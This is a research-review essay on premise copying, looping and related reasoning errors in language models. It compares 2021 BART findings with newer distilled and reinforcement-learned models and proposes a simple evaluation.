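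Loops are an extreme form of repetition. Duan and colleagues tested models on 700 problems designed to cause them, such as long division, truth-teller puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got stuck repeating statements on 44.86% of the problems. The rate was 1.28% for DeepSeek's own reasoning model, and 0.29% for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 in their thinking modes. Gemini and Claude never looped on the AIME 2025 competition problems. But a model can copy a premise once without looping, so a low loop rate doesn't imply a low copying rate.

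One loop looks very much like premise copying. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenThinker3-1.5B worked on a problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, each in alphabetical order. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept returning to the stated fact that each word is a sorted pair, and eventually repeated it without end. When QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs were used to train OpenThinker3-1.5B, took over just before the final loop, it made substantial progress, so an inference was available when the smaller model repeated the given fact.

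Circular reasoning, in the sense of assuming the conclusion, appears to be one of the less common faults in models' mathematical proofs. Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge proofs by ten models on 200 problems, and circular reasoning made up a fairly small share of the errors it found. People who checked a sample largely agreed with the judge on whether a proof was correct, but they did not check how it had labelled the types of error. Model judges can also miss errors in harder proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs of university-level problems, and a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 51% of the proofs that experts had found invalid.

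Hidden assumptions, such as using a theorem without showing that its conditions hold, were much more frequent in the proofs that Guo and colleagues studied. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) attributes all eight failed proofs in its audit to "premise smuggling", one of its categories for proofs that depend on unjustified claims. Neither count is evidence about premise copying, because both errors add something the problem did not provide, while copying only repeats what it did.

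### Do the older findings carry over?

The clearest result from 2021 concerned a narrow problem. BART had learned to draw conclusions from sentences of one form, and it copied a premise when the same facts came in another. A large model prompted to draw a conclusion has had no such narrow fine-tuning and has seen far more ways of phrasing an identity statement, so rewording a premise is unlikely to make it copy as BART did. The best setting in 2021, two paraphrases per example, has no obvious counterpart for such a model.

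Reinforcement learning also changes what training rewards. BART's loss gave credit for each correctly predicted word, so copying most of a premise could earn most of the credit. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain that copies premises gets the full reward when the answer is right and none when it is wrong. Zhai and colleagues prove that in their model of reasoning, rewards that ignore length always favour more steps, so no finite average length is optimal. To fix this, they subtract a small amount for each step. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a correct 10-step solution would earn 0.90, and the same solution with two copied premises would earn 0.88. The penalty would be the same if the model had restated those premises in order to use them.

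A prompted model can also decline to draw a conclusion, which most step models could not do. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024) instructs models to write what follows from two premises, or "Nothing follows" if no conclusion does. This option should reduce copying from incompatible premises, but it could also hide a failure to infer if a model that would otherwise have copied a premise declines when a conclusion exists. An evaluation would have to count both copied premises and incorrect "Nothing follows" answers.

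Part of the older work probably still applies, because many smaller reasoning models usually learn by next-token prediction, as BART did. These models are distilled, which means they are trained on chains written by a larger model. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's behaviour perfectly, the rates would have been about the same.

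They explain the gap with a proposition. Suppose the training chains make the correct inference with probability 1 − p and take an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability p. If the student cannot identify which of n equally common inferences fits the context, it can do no better than divide 1 − p equally among them. Each inference then gets probability (1 − p)/n, while the easy step keeps probability p.

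In their experiment, small models learned to find paths through a graph with five branches. The training examples made progress 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the branches apart would give each one a probability of 14%, so returning to the start would be its most probable move. On the harder of two such graphs, the trained models did loop heavily when sampling was close to deterministic. More random sampling reduced the loops, but the chains were still much longer than necessary because the models hadn't learned which branch to take.

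The proposition does not directly explain why BART copied after training on templates, because the reference conclusions in that data were never copies, which made p effectively zero. It suggests why wider coverage could help a distilled model. If more varied examples make the correct inference easier to recognise, the model no longer spreads probability over many alternatives. Paraphrasing would help only if unfamiliar wording caused the difficulty.

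Duan and colleagues' results are consistent with a difference between training methods, but they do not prove one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a distilled model, repeated statements on 36.00% of the problems, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, did so on 5.77%. However, a distilled version of Qwen3-8B repeated statements on 6.29% of the problems, compared with 10.43% for the standard Qwen3-8B. The quality of the training chains or of the starting model may matter more than the method.

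The older findings are therefore most likely to apply to small models trained on written reasoning, especially when the training examples are narrow. The evidence does not show whether large models trained with reinforcement learning still copy premises much, or whether paraphrased or more varied training data would reduce the copying.

Researchers could measure this with little effort by giving current models the RSA items and the QASC fact pairs from 2021, and asking for one new conclusion from each pair. Half the prompts would allow "nothing follows" as an answer. Annotators would count copied premises in the final answers and, where the reasoning is visible, mark whether each restated premise led to an inference. Running the same items on one model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training changes the rate of copying.
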